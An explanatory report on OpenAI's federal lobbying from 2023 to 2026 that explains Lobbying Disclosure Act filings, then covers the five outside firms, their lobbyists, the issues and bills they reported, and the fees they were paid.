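# OpenAI's outside lobbying firms in Washington, 2024–2025

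## What do US lobbying firms have to disclose about a client?

OpenAI has had registered lobbyists in Washington since October 2023. Some are its own employees, and others work for law firms and lobbying companies that it pays. Most of what the public can learn about their work comes from forms that OpenAI and these firms must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995.

Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced that law and set exact definitions and money thresholds, and amendments in 2007 introduced electronic filing and more frequent reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* (2021). The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect the forms and publish them online. They cannot write binding rules, but their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains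 to filers how they interpret the law. The US attorney for the District of Columbia enforces it.

### Who has to register

A firm's disclosure duties depend first on whether anyone there counts as a lobbyist for the client. A person counts as one if the client pays for their services, they make more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they spend on that client over any three months. Research and planning for a contact count towards the 20 percent. A contact is a call, meeting, letter or email to a covered official on matters such as legislation or regulation. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, White House staff and the political appointees who run the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered.

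Since 1 January 2025, a firm with at least one lobbyist working for a client must register if it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. For an organisation with in-house lobbyists (employees who lobby for their own employer), the threshold is $16,000 of lobbying expenses in a quarter. OpenAI's first firms registered under the older limits, which Inside Political Law's *LDA Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) lists as $3,000 and $14,000.

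The dollar thresholds for registration are low enough that any serious contract exceeds them. A firm is more likely to avoid registering because none of its employees meets the definition of a lobbyist. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. The first makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The second spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist under the definition, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

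A firm can do political work for a client well before its name appears in the filings, because some of that work, such as coaching a witness, does not by itself require the firm to register. In spring 2023, the law firm DLA Piper helped Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prepare for a Senate hearing on AI, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023). The firm began federal lobbying for OpenAI that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on 'Hard' Regulation Task* (2023).

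A lobbying firm must register a client within 45 days of being hired to make lobbying contacts, or of making its second contact if that comes first. A firm whose contract starts on 1 January can register as late as 14 February, and its first financial figures are due on 20 April.

### A registration, line by line

A lobbying firm first files a registration, form LD-1, with a separate one for each client. *Lobbying Registration* (2023), which the law firm Akin Gump filed for OpenAI, is a typical example.

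Line 1 gives the effective date, 21 November 2023, when the duty to register arose. It is the best date the forms offer for the start of the lobbying. The signature is dated 22 December, 31 days later and two weeks before the deadline. Line 1 is the better date to use for a hire, since the signature only shows when the form was filed.

The firm identifies itself on lines 3 to 6 and names the client on line 7. The client here is "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", an OpenAI company with an address in San Francisco. On line 9, the firm briefly describes the client's business ("Artificial intelligence research and deployment").

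On line 10, the firm must name every employee who has lobbied or expects to lobby for the client, along with any covered government post that person held in the previous 20 years. Akin Gump named four people, including Reginald Babin, who was chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer from 2020 to 2022. The column for past posts is blank for another of the four, Hans Rickhoff, which means only that the firm reported no covered post in that period. A lobbyist with a blank entry may still have worked in government, for instance in an agency job below the level of political appointee.

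On line 11, the firm picks from a fixed list of three-letter issue codes. The list had no code for artificial intelligence, so Akin Gump chose CPI (computer industry), CSP (consumer issues, safety and products) and SCI (science and technology). On line 12, the firm lists the specific current and expected lobbying issues. Akin Gump's whole entry was "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence."

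The remaining lines cover less common situations. Line 13 is for any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps direct it, line 14 is for foreign owners and backers, and line 15 is for lobbyists convicted of offenses such as bribery or fraud. Akin Gump entered no names in any of them. The form has no line for a fee, so a registration shows that a client has hired a firm but not how much it pays.

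### A quarterly report

Lobbying firms report their income from a client on form LD-2, which is due 20 days after each quarter ends. Organisations with their own lobbyists use the same form. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, shows all the form's parts. OpenAI's representative signed the report on 20 January 2026, the deadline.

An outside firm reports its income from the client on line 12, while an organisation like OpenAI reports its expenses on line 13 instead. OpenAI entered $890,000. The database stores the two lines as separate fields. For example, Mercury Public Affairs (2026), a lobbying company that also works for OpenAI, filed a report on a different client, the civic group American Promise, and the record has 50,000 under income and nothing under expenses.

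Both figures are good-faith estimates. A filer with less than $5,000 to report ticks a box instead of giving an amount, and everyone else rounds to the nearest $10,000. The Clerk and the Secretary give the example of a firm that earns $5,700 and reports $10,000. A reported $50,000 can mean anything from about $45,000 to $55,000, so the error over four quarters can reach $20,000 in either direction. That matters for a small contract but hardly at all for a total in the millions.

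Reported income also leaves out what the client pays the firm for other work. This limits what the figure shows for law firms such as Akin Gump and DLA Piper, which can advise a company on contracts or litigation while they lobby for it. The figure does include expenses that the firm bills back to the client. Firms report income for the quarter in which they earned it, even if the client pays later.

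After the dollar figures, the filer completes a separate page for each issue code, listing the specific issues and the government bodies that the lobbyists contacted. OpenAI completed three pages. Under CPI (computer industry), it listed artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright, and named the House, the Senate and the White House Office. Under CPT (copyright, patents and trademarks), it listed AI and copyright, and named only the House and the Senate. Under SCI (science and technology), it listed the same issues as under CPI, but with privacy in place of copyright, and named the same bodies plus the Departments of Commerce and Labor.

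Finally, the filer lists the lobbyists active on each issue. OpenAI listed Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas, with only Dorn and Rimkunas on the copyright page. The column for past government posts is empty for all four, but this does not necessarily mean they held none. A filer that has disclosed a lobbyist's posts once for a client does not have to repeat them, so they may appear only in the registration or the first quarterly report that names the lobbyist.

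A registered firm must file a report every quarter until it ends the registration. If it did no lobbying for the client that quarter, it ticks a "no activity" box but still reports any income from a retainer. Firms and individual lobbyists also file form LD-203 twice a year, but it covers their own political contributions, not their work for a client.

### What the forms leave out

Neither form has a line for the client's position on an issue. The Clerk and the Secretary require a quarterly report to list issue codes, specific issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists, and the interest of any foreign entity. Filers must give the number of any bill involved and describe the issue well enough for a member of the public to understand it from the form alone. The Clerk and the Secretary's model entry, for a client interested in a defence spending bill, names the bill, the title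 and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration", but would be the same whether the client wanted more money for restoration or less.

In practice, reports are often less specific. OpenAI's report for the end of 2025 lists no bill numbers. By contrast, ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page on the work of the outside lobbyists Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, lists four bills by name. A general entry may mean that the lobbyists discussed AI policy in general or that the filer kept the wording broad, and the form doesn't show which.

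The filings also don't name the officials contacted. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires only "a statement of the Houses of Congress and the Federal agencies contacted". Filers pick these from a menu, and the entry is "Senate" whether a lobbyist met one senator once or had fifty meetings with thirty offices. The form has no line for dates or the number of contacts. Readers also can't tell which lobbyist contacted which body, because lobbyists who did only background work on an issue are listed with the colleagues who made the calls.

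Some people who lobby are never named in the disclosures. The Clerk and the Secretary give the example of a chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss a contract with an official but spends less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying. His company must include the trip and a share of his salary in its lobbying expenses, but it does not list him as a lobbyist. The same would apply to Altman. The LDA's definition of lobbying excludes lobbying of state governments and advertising campaigns aimed at voters, although an organisation that chooses to report under the tax code's definitions must include their cost.

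Each report gives one dollar figure for the quarter, however many issues it covers. Congress.wiki's *OpenAI*, an unofficial page built from the filings, ranks issues by splitting each filing's amount evenly among them. The even split is the site's assumption, and no firm has reported such a split.

Anyone who knowingly fails to comply can face a civil fine of up to $200,000, and up to five years in prison if they also act corruptly. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate review the filings and write to filers about any defects. Filers then have 60 days to respond before the matter can go to the US attorney.

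### How to find every OpenAI filing

Anyone can search the Senate's online database by client, firm, lobbyist, year or type of filing. The difficulty with OpenAI is its name. Each firm types the client's name for itself, and the firms have not agreed on one:

- **OpenAI OpCo, LLC** is the client in the filings of Akin Gump, of the law firm Hogan Lovells (with "OPCO" in capitals) and of OpenAI itself.
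- **OpenAI** is the client in Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024).
- **Open AI**, with a space, leads to the filings of Mercury Public Affairs.

The database also ties each client record to a single registrant, so even a search for the correct name can give a partial answer. LegiList, another unofficial copy of the data, has a page for the client "OpenAI" with seven filings, all from Miller Strategies. A reader who saw only that page would think OpenAI had one outside firm. The page's "Expenses" column has a dash in every row, probably because outside firms report income instead. But Miller Strategies reported $150,000 for the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Sam Altman*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

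The safe method is to search all three spellings, list every firm that comes up, and then search for each firm by name. Subcontracting adds another variant, because a subcontracted firm should register its client as the firm that hired it "on behalf of" the company that wants the lobbying.

When an amendment replaces an earlier report, only the later figure should count toward a firm's total fees. Mercury's filings, for example, include both a third-quarter report and a later amendment to a third-quarter report (type "3A" in the database). A firm that has stopped work should have filed a termination report with an end date. If it hasn't, its registration is still open.

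OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, groups the variants of a client's name under one heading, adds the quarters into yearly totals, sorts clients by industry and traces lobbyists' earlier government jobs. It also tries not to count a firm's fee twice when the client's own expenses already include it. This makes companies much easier to compare, but the totals still rely on the same rounded estimates, and the issue codes do not separate AI from the rest of computing. Identifying AI lobbying requires reading the specific issues in the filings. The advocacy group Public Citizen did this for *Generative Influence* (2026), searching five years of data for lobbyists who reported work on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles.

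### OpenAI's own registration

In June 2023 OpenAI had not yet registered to lobby, though it planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist, as Politico Pro noted in *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023). Its own registration took effect on 3 October 2023. The registration form lists OpenAI OpCo, LLC as both registrant and client, because an organisation with in-house lobbyists counts as its own client.

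OpenAI's registration listed one lobbyist, Chan Park, who had joined that month as head of US policy and partnerships and would lobby on AI research and development. Park had worked in Congress for eight years, then at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, and joined Microsoft's lobbying team in 2019, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby*. Starting that quarter, OpenAI had to report its lobbying expenses, including what it paid outside firms.

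## Which firms did OpenAI hire, and when?

Between October 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI hired five outside firms to lobby the federal government. The Revolving Door Project's totals for those years, which cover all three spellings of OpenAI's name, include only these five firms. OpenAI also hired firms in California, New York, Illinois and Texas, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not cover state lobbying.

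| Firm | Registration took effect | Registration filed | Lobbyists named | Still paid in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | 2 October 2023 | By 17 November 2023 | Tony Samp, Steven Phillips | Yes |
| Akin Gump | 21 November 2023 | 22 December 2023 | Ed Pagano, Reginald Babin, Hans Rickhoff, Casey Higgins | Yes |
| Hogan Lovells | 11 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 | Norm Coleman | No |
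| Miller Strategies | 11 November 2024 | 20 December 2024 | Jeffrey Miller, Jonathan Hiler | Yes |
| Mercury Public Affairs | April–June 2025 (estimate) | Due by mid-August 2025 | Cheri Bustos, Nicholas Bustos, Jonathan Pyatt | Yes |

### DLA Piper

DLA Piper's registration took effect one day before OpenAI's. *OpenAI registers to lobby* reported the filing on 17 November 2023, a day after the 45-day deadline, so the firm probably filed late in that period.

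DLA Piper had worked with OpenAI before registering to lobby for it, helping Altman prepare for his Senate hearing in spring 2023. In the second quarter of that year, the firm's lobbying contract ended with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised an open letter that spring calling for a pause in "giant" AI experiments. The firm had represented the institute since the end of 2020, according to Politico's *The law firm acting as OpenAI's sherpa in Washington* (2023). The dates don't show whether it dropped the institute to work for OpenAI.

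Samp heads DLA Piper's AI policy practice. He worked for Representative Nick Lampson, a Texas Democrat, and for Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, in both the House and the Senate. Heinrich sponsored the CREATE AI Act, one of the four bills that ProPublica lists under DLA Piper's work for OpenAI. ProPublica shows no past government post for Phillips.

DLA Piper advertises Samp's background in *Tony Samp named to Washingtonian magazine's 2024 list* (2024), which repeats the magazine's description of him as a lobbyist for OpenAI and founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) calls the group the Senate AI Caucus.

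DLA Piper also employs prominent people whom ProPublica does not list as lobbyists for OpenAI. Richard Burr, a Republican, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee before he joined the firm. Bennett Borden, a former CIA data scientist, leads a team of about ten data scientists in its AI practice. There is no evidence that either man advised on OpenAI's account, though either could have done so without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist.

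### Akin Gump

The second firm, Akin Gump, brought a larger team with more senior government experience. One member, Ed Pagano, was Barack Obama's liaison to the Senate from 2012 to 2014. Before that, he was a senior counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee and chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat. The committee mattered to OpenAI because Altman had testified before one of its subcommittees in May 2023.

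Reginald Babin worked for Chuck Schumer for five years, first as counsel and then as chief counsel, and left in 2022. Schumer was Senate majority leader when OpenAI hired Akin Gump, so his office had the most say over whether an AI bill would reach the Senate floor. He was also leading the Senate's work on AI. He and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, brought technology executives together to discuss AI policy and developed a roadmap for regulating AI.

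Casey Higgins worked for Paul Ryan, a Wisconsin Republican, for most of the period from 2011 to 2019, and was his policy assistant and trade counsel when he was speaker of the House. Akin Gump listed no previous position for Hans Rickhoff, a partner at the firm.

Akin Gump's registration took effect four days after OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. Bloomberg Law noted the overlap, which is weak evidence that the leadership crisis led to the hire, because OpenAI was already expanding in Washington before the board acted. It had registered its own lobbyist, hired DLA Piper and advertised for a congressional lead that autumn. Bloomberg Law interpreted the two hires as a sign that OpenAI wanted to engage more seriously with lawmakers working on AI rules, which fits the job advertisement.

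### Hogan Lovells

Hogan Lovells named only one lobbyist, Norm Coleman, a Republican who represented Minnesota in the Senate from 2003 to 2009. Coleman signed the registration on 8 March 2024, 57 days after it took effect, though the law allows 45.

This contract seems to have been the shortest of the five. The firm reported only $20,000 from OpenAI in total, and it does not appear among the firms OpenAI paid in the first quarter of 2026, so its lobbying had stopped by the end of 2025. The small total suggests it stopped much earlier.

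### Miller Strategies

Miller Strategies' registration took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Jeffrey Miller founded the firm in 2017. According to InfluenceWatch's online profile *Miller Strategies, LLC*, he ran Rick Perry's 2016 presidential campaign and was a major fundraiser for Trump in 2024. He was also a longtime confidant of Kevin McCarthy, the former Republican speaker of the House.

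None of this is on the registration form. The column for past government posts is blank for Miller because he built his connections through campaigns and fundraising, which the form doesn't cover. His colleague Jonathan Hiler has a long entry. Hiler was director of legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence, and legislative director for Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, in both the House and the Senate. Someone who read only the form would think Hiler was the better connected of the two.

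OpenAI probably hired Miller to gain access to the new administration. Sludge's *Trump-Tied Lobbying Firms Rake in Hundreds of New Clients* describes a rush of business after the election to firms founded by Trump fundraisers, including Miller Strategies. Altman also gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. But the filing doesn't prove the motive. The two sides could have started talking weeks before the election, and the form has no field for the client's reasons.

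### Mercury Public Affairs

Mercury's registration to lobby for OpenAI probably took effect between April and June 2025, because a firm has to report for the quarter in which its registration takes effect and Mercury's first listed report is for the second quarter. Congress.wiki lists the registration, then reports for the last three quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

The best-known of Mercury's three lobbyists for OpenAI is Cheri Bustos, an Illinois Democrat who served in the House from 2013 to 2023. The column for past posts can be wrong. In the U.S. Senate's database, a Mercury filing for another client lists her past post as "Senate 2013-2023", although she served in the House.

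Mercury also has a close connection to Trump through Susie Wiles, who was its co-chair while she advised his 2024 campaign and then became White House chief of staff. Mercury did not list Wiles among its lobbyists for OpenAI, but it did list a former Democratic congresswoman, who would be more useful with Democrats in Congress than with a Republican White House. These choices weigh against the reasonable suspicion that OpenAI hired Mercury for its connection to Trump.

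### Did OpenAI switch from Democrats to Republicans?

OpenAI's choice of lobbyists seems to have partly followed the party in power. It hired Schumer's former counsel when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, then a Trump fundraiser after Trump won. Of the six people that DLA Piper and Akin Gump named in 2023, three had worked for Democrats and one for Republicans. The next three, at Hogan Lovells and Miller Strategies, were all Republicans.

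However, OpenAI was hiring Republicans well before the election. Higgins was on Akin Gump's first registration, and Coleman's work began almost ten months before Trump won. OpenAI also kept both of its original firms after the change of government and then added Bustos. Of the twelve people in the table, four have a clear Democratic background and four have a clear Republican one. OpenAI therefore seems to have added Republican contacts without giving up its Democratic ones. But a firm can change who works on an account, so the people on the first registration may not have done most of the work in 2025.

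In July 2025, Samp told the *Financial Times* that Washington could become a huge buyer of new technology and that its approval helps win the public's trust, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. He was speaking about the industry in general, but the point about government buying clearly applied to OpenAI, which had won a $200 million Defense Department contract the month before. A company that sells to the government has reason to lobby whichever party is in power, and it needs new contacts when a new president takes office.

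### OpenAI's own lobbyists

Chan Park, OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist, had been senior director of congressional affairs at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. By the third quarter of 2025 he had three colleagues. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, gives the past posts that OpenAI left blank in its report for the end of that year:

- **Chan Park** was general counsel for the Senate Judiciary Committee.
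- **Matt Rimkunas** was deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican.
- **Justin Oswald** was chief of staff to Representative Grace Meng, a New York Democrat.
- **Meghan Dorn** worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

Like the outside firms, the in-house team has people from both parties. All four came from Congress, although OpenAI's report for the end of 2025 shows that the team also contacted the White House and two departments. Of the people named in the registrations, Pagano and Hiler had the clearest White House experience, and both worked for outside firms. Companies with their own lobbyists often hire outside firms for specialist contacts, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

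The list of four omits Chris Lehane, a veteran Democratic operative and one of OpenAI's most prominent political hires. He joined as a vice president in early 2024, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to join Washington lobbying group BSA The Software Alliance*. Like Altman, he could shape the company's lobbying without being a registered lobbyist. OpenAI also gained representation in Washington by joining BSA, a trade group that includes Microsoft and Oracle. BSA's lobbyists don't appear in a search for OpenAI's filings either.

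### From 3 lobbyists to 18

OpenSecrets' *Behind the AI boom* (2025) counts 3 lobbyists for OpenAI in 2023 and 18 in 2024. It calls this a nearly seven-fold increase, but these figures amount to a six-fold increase.

The 2023 figure of three lobbyists also looks too low. Registrations that took effect that year named seven people: Samp and Phillips at DLA Piper, four at Akin Gump, and Park. The count appears to omit the Akin Gump team, which the firm disclosed only in late December. If the starting point is seven, the number of lobbyists grew about two and a half times.

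The 2024 figure, by contrast, is higher than the number of people listed in the registrations. The four firms that OpenAI had hired by the end of 2024 named nine people between them. Adding the in-house team brings the total to at most 13, five short of the 2024 figure. The firms probably added most of the other five in quarterly reports, which doesn't require a new registration. Some may be duplicates, because databases can count one person twice when the spelling of a name varies. Congress.wiki, for example, has separate entries for "Jonathan Pyatt" and "Jon Pyatt" at Mercury.

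Even an accurate count of lobbyists would be a poor measure of how much lobbying took place. An outside lobbyist who spends a few hours a month on OpenAI counts the same as a full-time employee, and Samp also lobbies for the robotics company Boston Dynamics. OpenSecrets notes that the increase coincided with a surge in data center construction. But there was also a presidential election in 2024, and state legislatures considered hundreds of AI bills, so it is unclear from the timing which of these led OpenAI to add lobbyists.

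### Changes in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI was still paying DLA Piper, Akin Gump, Miller Strategies and Mercury. It had not added a firm since Mercury, although any hired after March would not appear in that quarter's reports.

OpenAI was also adding to its own staff. In April, it hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). The article compares OpenAI's approach to a political campaign and links the hires to fights over data centers and energy use. OpenAI expanded its policy team again in September, as both parties stepped up efforts to regulate AI across the country, according to Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

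## What did the firms say they lobbied on?

All five of OpenAI's outside firms reported lobbying on artificial intelligence, and most wrote little more than that. The extra detail comes from the issue codes, four bills that DLA Piper named early on, and two subjects that Akin Gump was listing by early 2026.

### Codes and wording

Three of the firms' registrations can be compared with OpenAI's own report for the end of 2025:

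| Filing | Issue codes | Specific issues |
|---|---|---|
| Akin Gump, registration, November 2023 | CPI, CSP, SCI | "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence" |
| Hogan Lovells, registration, January 2024 | SCI, CPI, CPT | "Artificial intelligence research and deployment" |
| Miller Strategies, registration, November 2024 | SCI, CPI, CPT, ENG | "General issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment" |
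| OpenAI, report for October–December 2025 | CPI, CPT, SCI | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy |

The other two firms were no more precise. For 2023 to 2025, the Revolving Door Project lists DLA Piper's lobbying subject as legislative and regulatory proposals and oversight affecting the development and deployment of AI, and Mercury's as AI policy issues. Congress.wiki also links Mercury's work to science and technology.

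Hogan Lovells' entry describes OpenAI's business better than any question before Congress. Akin Gump used the same five words on its form to explain what OpenAI does, and Miller Strategies used them too, after the words "general issues." Hogan Lovells and Miller Strategies also described OpenAI's business in identical sentences about building safe artificial general intelligence. OpenAI may have supplied the text, or Miller Strategies may have copied it from Hogan Lovells' earlier public form.

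The term "artificial intelligence" also becomes less specific each year. Public Citizen found that the share of federal lobbyists who reported work on AI rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 26 percent in 2025. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said AI had become "the bucket where everything gets dumped", including workforce policy, national security and children's online safety.

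Only Akin Gump chose the consumer safety code (CSP), and it left out the code for copyright, patents and trademarks (CPT). Hogan Lovells included CPT in a registration that took effect about two weeks after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The timing suggests a possible connection to the lawsuit, but the firm didn't mention copyright in its description.

Miller Strategies was the only one of the three firms to choose the energy code (ENG). It chose the code ten weeks before Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. So energy was probably on OpenAI's agenda in Washington before the public knew about Stargate.

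### The bills

Bill numbers are the most informative entries in OpenAI's filings. ProPublica lists four bills that DLA Piper reported lobbying on, and OpenAI named at least three others in its own reports for 2024.

| Bill | Named by | What it would have done | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.3312, AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | DLA Piper | Required transparency reports for AI used in important decisions, such as hiring, and safety certification for the riskiest systems | Senate committee approval, July 2024 |
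| S.2770, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | DLA Piper | Banned deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video of federal candidates | Senate committee approval, May 2024 |
| S.2714, CREATE AI Act | DLA Piper | Set up a national pool of computing power and data for researchers | Senate committee approval, July 2024 |
| H.R.6936, Federal AI Risk Management Act | DLA Piper | Made federal agencies follow the government's voluntary AI risk guidelines | Introduced in the House |
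| NO FAKES Act | OpenAI | Given people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness | Introduced in both chambers |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | OpenAI | Created a federal center for research on AI reliability | House committee approval, September 2024 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | OpenAI | Given the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Senate committee approval, July 2024 |

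None of the seven bills passed before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so they all lapsed. The narrower ones still seemed to have some chance of passing in autumn 2024, when Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative Regulatory Litigation Update*, a law firm's quarterly review, noted that bills with committee approval and support from both parties might advance after the November election.

ProPublica doesn't give the quarter in which DLA Piper named each bill. H.R.6936 was introduced in January 2024 and was on ProPublica's list by June, so DLA Piper must have named it in its report for January to March 2024, the only quarterly report due in that time that could have included it. The other three bills date from 2023, so DLA Piper could have named them in its first report.

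S.3312 would have imposed duties on AI companies, so OpenAI had an interest in its details. H.R.6936 was aimed at government agencies, but companies hoping to sell to them would have had to meet their new requirements. The CREATE AI Act would have funded computing that academics could use, and OpenAI had little reason to oppose it.

The forms don't record positions on these bills, but OpenAI publicly endorsed the NO FAKES Act in 2024. It also backed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025).

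### Did the reports become less specific?

OpenAI named bills in its own reports in 2024, but by the last quarter of 2025 it listed only broad subjects. It did much the same in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

The end of the 2023–2024 Congress explains part of this, since OpenAI could no longer lobby on bills that had lapsed. But the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act reintroduced it in April 2025, so by the end of the year OpenAI must have stopped either working on that bill or naming it. Another possible reason is that AI policy under Trump "has largely been dictated from the White House down", as Axios put it, and an executive order has no bill number to report.

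The outside firms don't show the same trend:

- **Akin Gump** became more specific. For the first quarter of 2026, the Revolving Door Project lists data centers and AI and workforce development alongside AI legislation and regulation. Its summary for 2023 to 2025 has only the last of these.
- **Miller Strategies** seems not to have changed. LegiList shows the same four codes in all seven of its filings, from the registration to early 2026, and the firm was still reporting "general issues" at the end of that period.
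- **Mercury** was still reporting AI policy issues in early 2026.
- **DLA Piper** is harder to judge. The Revolving Door Project mentions no bills in its summary of the firm's work for 2023 to 2025, although DLA Piper named at least four in that period. The absence of bills from its summary for early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the firm had stopped naming them.

It is also unclear when Akin Gump added its new subjects. The watchdog summarized more than two years of reports in one phrase, so the firm may have first mentioned data centers or the workforce in 2025. The first quarter of 2026 is only the latest possible date for the change.

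Other filers give more detail on the same form. Axios found that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, listed Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" for the first quarter of 2026. Those were the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same quarter, but the subjects Axios reported from OpenAI's filing do not indicate this.

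OpenAI's state lobbying is easier to follow because the subjects the Revolving Door Project lists for OpenAI's lobbyists in California and New York include bill numbers. Among them are California's SB 53 and New York's S6953, which both set safety rules for developers of the most advanced models.

### What can be inferred about OpenAI's aims?

OpenAI set out many of its federal positions in two submissions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. It sent the first in March, when the office was collecting ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan, and the second in October, when the office asked which regulations were holding AI back. The submissions show what OpenAI wanted from the government while the firms were working for it, but they aren't evidence of what a particular firm told a particular official.

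**State AI laws.** In March, OpenAI proposed that AI developers work with the federal government voluntarily and get protection from state AI laws in return. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, discussed a memo with similar priorities at the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile of him. Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that spring, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that his administration considered burdensome.

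None of the descriptions in the table of filings mentions state laws. Akin Gump's "legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence" is broad enough to include lobbying for the freeze, but it doesn't show whether the firm ever raised the subject.

**Copyright.** OpenAI asked the government in March to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material, and it listed copyright in its lobbying report for the end of 2025. It probably lobbied for the position it took in March, because it was defending itself against copyright lawsuits and had no reason to seek stricter rules on training.

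**Energy and data centers.** In its October submission, OpenAI (2025) said it would secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts of its Stargate commitment by the end of the year, ahead of schedule. It also urged the country to build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. But OpenAI did not use the energy code in its own lobbying report for that quarter, so a search of the filings by that code alone would miss the report. OpenAI may have counted the subject under "cloud computing and infrastructure", or left energy to Miller Strategies.

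**Workforce.** In the October submission, OpenAI also promoted its plans to certify workers' AI skills and to connect Stargate sites with local training partners from 2026. Its lobbyists contacted the Department of Labor that quarter, but OpenAI listed no issue related to jobs or training. By the following quarter, Akin Gump was reporting workforce development as a lobbying issue. This sequence suggests that OpenAI was asking for help with its plans, but its lobbyists could equally have been answering officials' questions about AI and unemployment.

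**Government as a customer.** Lehane's memo also listed wider government use of AI as a priority. The defense issue code does not appear on any of the three registrations above or in OpenAI's report for the end of 2025, despite OpenAI's Defense Department contract. Staff who don't count as lobbyists may have handled the sale, or the lobbyists may have reported the subject under science and technology.

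The 2025 submissions are a poor guide to the firms' earlier work. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Axios contrasts his support for broad regulation at that time with later efforts to avoid it. Akin Gump began work six months after the hearing and still represented OpenAI when the company asked for relief from state laws. The firm reported lobbying on "legislation and regulation," which could describe either supporting regulation or seeking relief from it.

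### Critics' reading and OpenAI's account

The Revolving Door Project describes OpenAI's spending in early 2026 as an effort "to stymie regulation". The group's best evidence comes from the states rather than the federal filings. In 2024, OpenAI opposed two California bills: SB 1047, on the safety of the largest models, and AB 2930, on automated decisions. The company also took credit for New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers, ending up close to California's SB 53.

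However, OpenAI has supported some regulation. It publicly backed an Illinois bill similar to the California and New York laws, and although it did not endorse SB 53, a spokesperson was "happy with the outcome". Shawn Chauhan, a software engineer quoted by the Revolving Door Project, sees this support as strategic, arguing that a company can shape a federal standard more easily once it has presented itself as responsible in the states.

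OpenAI's actions are consistent with wanting one light national standard, built mainly on disclosure and voluntary testing. Critics object that such a standard would be too weak and that OpenAI would have too much say in writing it. The disagreement is mostly about whether those rules would be adequate, which can't be determined from lobbying forms.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) argues that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, not any single company. In it, the company also accepts a responsibility to be clear about its policy positions and "how we're advocating for them". One easy way to do that would be to name bills again in its quarterly reports, as it did in 2024.

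## How much were the firms paid, and how does that compare with OpenAI's own lobbying spending?

OpenAI's five outside firms reported about $2.05 million in fees from October 2023 to the end of 2025. OpenAI reported $5.01 million in lobbying expenses for the same period. That total should already include the fees, so the firms account for about 41 percent of it.

### What each firm earned

The Revolving Door Project gives each firm's total for 2023 to 2025 and its fee for the first quarter of 2026:

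| Firm | Quarters covered, to end of 2025 | Total fees | Average per quarter | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller Strategies | 5 | $680,000 | $136,000 | $150,000 |
| Akin Gump | 8 or 9 | $640,000 | $71,000–$80,000 | $80,000 |
| DLA Piper | 9 | $590,000 | $66,000 | $50,000 |
| Mercury Public Affairs | 3 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Hogan Lovells | Unclear | $20,000 | – | None |
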